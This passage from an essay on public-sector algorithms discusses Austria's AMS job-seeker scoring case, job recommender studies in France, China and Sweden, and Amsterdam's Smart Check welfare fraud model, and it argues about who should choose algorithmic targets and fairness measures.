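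The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled in its favour in December 2020. The authority then took the case to the VwGH, which ordered a reassessment, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR*. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court found no breach of the GDPR's ban on automated individual decisions, because advisers kept meaningful authority and could override the system. The court did not allow a further ordinary appeal.

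The victory came too late to be of much use. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the project is permanently over because the AMS had to delete all the data for AMAS in 2020.

The court's reasoning also gives limited reassurance about who would really have made the decisions. An adviser who can override a score may rarely do so, especially if she sees many people a day and has to explain each exception. Even if she overrode scores often, she could not change the rule that people in the bottom tier get less help.

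### What public job sites show women and men

Employment services also use recommenders to suggest vacancies. The recommenders are usually trained to predict clicks, applications and hires, so women may keep seeing the jobs women have usually taken.

Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, tested this on a system they developed with the French employment service, which was not using it for job seekers at the time. The data covered 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million advertisements in one region, and the system learned from about 240,000 hires. The system did not use sex as an input. Even so, its top recommendation for women paid 2.3% less on average than its top recommendation for men and involved 2.9 fewer hours a week. It was also 41 percentage points less likely to be in a male-dominated occupation, meaning one where women make up under 20% of those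 seeking such work.

Much of this gap reflected what people had asked for and were qualified to do. Among comparable women and men, the gap in male-dominated occupations fell from 22 points to 3 after the researchers allowed for search criteria and qualifications. The system preserved some segregation but did not amplify it. Among people who had found jobs, the gap after the same adjustment was 6 points in recommendations, compared with 14 points in actual hires.

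Whether to worry about the figure of 3 points or 41 depends on the service's target. If the service aims only to meet people's stated wishes, most of the gap is harmless. If it also aims to widen women's opportunities, it can't rely entirely on those wishes, because some women may have ruled out trades where they expected hostility.

Bied and colleagues also trained a version that made it hard for a second model to guess a person's sex from the recommender's internal data. This cut the unadjusted gap in male-dominated occupations from 24 points to 5 among comparable job seekers who had found work. However, the job a person took appeared in their top 20 recommendations slightly less often, in 33.5% of cases instead of 35.1%. The drop was larger for women (1.8 points) than for men (1.3). This test counts only the job someone took as correct, so recommending a better-paid job that a woman would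 have preferred but was never shown counts as a mistake. The real drop in quality could therefore be smaller, or larger if people ignored the new suggestions.

Private job boards may have an easier first step, which is to stop matching advertisements to the sex people declare on their CVs. The French system had no such input to remove. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) sent profiles that were identical except for sex to China's four largest job boards. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and used slightly more stereotypically female wording, such as requests for patience or beauty, mainly because the boards matched on declared sex.

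### A large experiment in Sweden

The best evidence that a public recommender can help people find work comes from Sweden. For *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) built one for Platsbanken, the public employment service's job board and the largest in the country. It suggested vacancies that people with similar clicks had viewed. Between April 2021 and March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which of 1.9 million users would see suggestions and which of 605,000 vacancies could appear in them.

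Users who saw suggestions clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often and applied for them 31% more often. Among registered job seekers, the share who had any earnings afterwards rose by 0.4 percentage points from 60.5%, a relative increase of 0.7%. The gain per person is small but worthwhile, because the service costs little to extend to everyone. The researchers found no significant sign that other job seekers lost out as a result, and women and men benefited similarly.

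On average, the system recommended jobs further from people's usual occupations than the jobs they clicked on, even though it was trained on past clicks. The main results don't show whether it preserved segregation, because they don't include the sex mix of the recommended occupations. For example, a care assistant who gets suggestions for preschool jobs has a wider choice of occupations but still sees mostly female-dominated ones.

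The effects on women and men may also differ elsewhere. Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues (2024) ran a trial in France with about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. Le Barbanchon and colleagues cite work by Behaghel's team as finding strong differences by gender.

### A job people like or a job they can get

A public service could reject clicks and hires as labels and aim directly at job seekers' welfare. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, work out what this would involve. Their formula for the value of showing someone a vacancy is:

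value = p × the average of max(U + ε − U*, 0)

Here p is the chance that an application succeeds, U is how good the job would be for someone with this person's characteristics, and ε is the person's own taste. U* is the lowest value at which applying is worth the trouble, and it rises as p falls. A system that predicts applications learns only whether a job reaches U*, while the formula also accounts for how far the job exceeds U* and how likely the person is to get it.

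In two field experiments with the French employment service, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined preferences and hiring chances than to those based on only one. An algorithm designed to approximate the formula came close to the best achievable welfare, as the researchers measured it. A simpler algorithm based on applications did almost as well, so the choice between the two labels mattered less than one might expect from the theory.

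This target serves the person looking for work, which is probably what most people expect of an employment service. But it can pass on an injustice through p. Suppose a woman would gain 10 units from a job as an electrician and 6 from one as a receptionist, and would have a 20% chance of getting either if employers were fair. Showing her the electrician's job would then be worth more (2.0 against 1.2). If prejudice halves her chance of getting that job, the value of showing it falls to 1.0 and the receptionist's job comes first. This may be good advice for her this month, but if the service gives it to every woman, employers who would have hired a female electrician will see fewer female applicants. A service that wants to change this has to accept some extra rejections for today's applicants or put pressure on employers directly, which is a decision about public policy.

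### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud check

Amsterdam took more care over fairness than most public bodies. From 2019, the city designed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and, eventually, age. The city trained it on data from about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. They found nothing wrong in more than half of investigations.

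The city wanted each group to bear the same burden of mistaken investigations:

people wrongly flagged in a group / all applicants in that group

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this with other measures for the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
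| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city rejected the last measure because it concerns the efficiency of the predictions more than the harm to vulnerable groups. That reason is sensible, but the measure the city chose also has a weakness. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If 13.7% of all applicants in each group were wrongly flagged, that would be 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, against 26% of the Dutch ones. The difference would shrink if nearly all applications were in order, as they probably are in everyday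 use.

The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants with serious errors in their applications and more to Western ones. This largely closed the nationality gap on the chosen measure. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not checked.

In the 2023 pilot, the model assessed nearly 1,600 real applications and was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. Lighthouse found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding problems. By contrast, the city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model performed better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but it considers the test for bias inconclusive.

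A pilot of this size could easily be inconclusive. If the model had wrongly flagged 40 out of 800 men and 49 out of 800 women, the difference would also be 22%, but it would amount to nine people and could well be due to chance. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, had required that the system not discriminate, and nobody could show that it didn't. He stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

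Stopping was reasonable, but it did not give applicants a fair system. The city went back to its caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often in the city's earlier tests.

### The clients who said no

Amsterdam had consulted the people affected through its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council heard about Smart Check in late 2021 and in March 2022 advised the city to stop. Its members objected to treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud, and to the lack of democratic control. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

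The city removed age and some other variables, then went ahead. So the council influenced the model's inputs but not the decision to build a fraud detector. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to approve. He may have been right, but the council's main objection was about proportion, and a better model would not have resolved that.

The council's opposition could not settle the matter either, because its members spoke for people who might face an investigation, and other residents also have a legitimate interest in how the city spends public money. It would have been fairer to require elected councillors to answer the objections publicly before the model assessed any real application. Instead, the councillors first heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that they were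 "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city had once promised them more say. In CBS's *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, Erkelens, describing Amsterdam's plans, said that the elected council must be the one to impose conditions on algorithms.

### Who may authorise a target?

Legislators have the strongest claim to set the target when a system decides who gets public help or faces an investigation. They debate in public and can be voted out. They don't need to understand the software to decide whether training should go first to people with the worst prospects or to those who would gain most from it. A law settling that question would have at least partly resolved the Austrian authority's complaint about vague powers, and would have forced a debate about the three tiers. Zußner (2026), in *Austria*, finds that Austrian law doesn't even contain a general definition of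 an automated decision.

A majority can also choose an unjust target. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and voters who don't receive welfare may care more about fraud than about mistaken investigations. Courts and equality bodies therefore need the power to protect minorities whatever the legislature decides. But courts are badly placed to choose the target themselves, because they answer the legal question in front of them, often years later. The Austrian judges, for example, could decide whether advisers had enough control without deciding who should get the courses.

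Agencies need some discretion, because lawmakers can't foresee every change in the data. An employment service should be able to correct a bad label or move a cut-off when unemployment rises. But it should not be able to switch from helping the worst-off to maximising the number of people in work and call this a technical update. One possible rule is that an agency should need fresh approval for any change that alters who gets priority.

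A public body that buys an algorithm can more easily overlook that someone chose its target. Xenidis notes that public bodies may build their algorithms or buy them from private companies, and that developers can introduce discrimination when they choose the target, predictors, fairness measures or thresholds. A vendor that sells one product to many customers has a reason to use whatever label is easiest to collect, and the buyer may think it has bought a measure of need. The hospital algorithm, for example, predicted costs instead of illness.

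Procurement can also be a safeguard if the public body chooses its target before inviting bids. Amsterdam planned to make fair algorithms a condition of its tenders, but "fair" is too vague for a contract, since the city's Smart Check model was biased against different groups on different measures. A contract should name the label and the fairness measure, require results for each group, and let the buyer test the system and change its cut-offs. Amsterdam could show journalists several versions of Smart Check partly because it had built the model itself. If a contract keeps the model secret, the city can't properly explain its decisions to the people it turns down.

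### When technical staff make policy

Even with a good law or contract, the people who build the system still make many choices. Smart Check flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer mistaken investigations but more missed errors, so setting it was a choice about how to treat poor people. Correcting for nationality but not for sex or parenthood was also a choice about whose burden mattered most. On Platsbanken, the researchers excluded roughly the most popular 15% of vacancies to avoid sending too many people to the same jobs, which was sensible but affected which employers got extra applicants.

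So technical staff end up making policy, often because nobody else has. They have to choose a number because the program can't run without one, but they can show elected representatives a few options and the consequences of each. In Amsterdam, they could have shown on a single page how many applicants each cut-off would wrongly flag, how many serious errors it would miss, and how both figures differed for women, parents and people of each nationality. Councillors could then have voted on a limit for mistaken investigations and left the staff to find a cut-off that met it.

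Such a page would still offer only different versions of a fraud check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That system might use much of the same data and methods. Adjusting Smart Check's fairness measure would not have led to it, because the city had asked its staff to look for people who should get less welfare.
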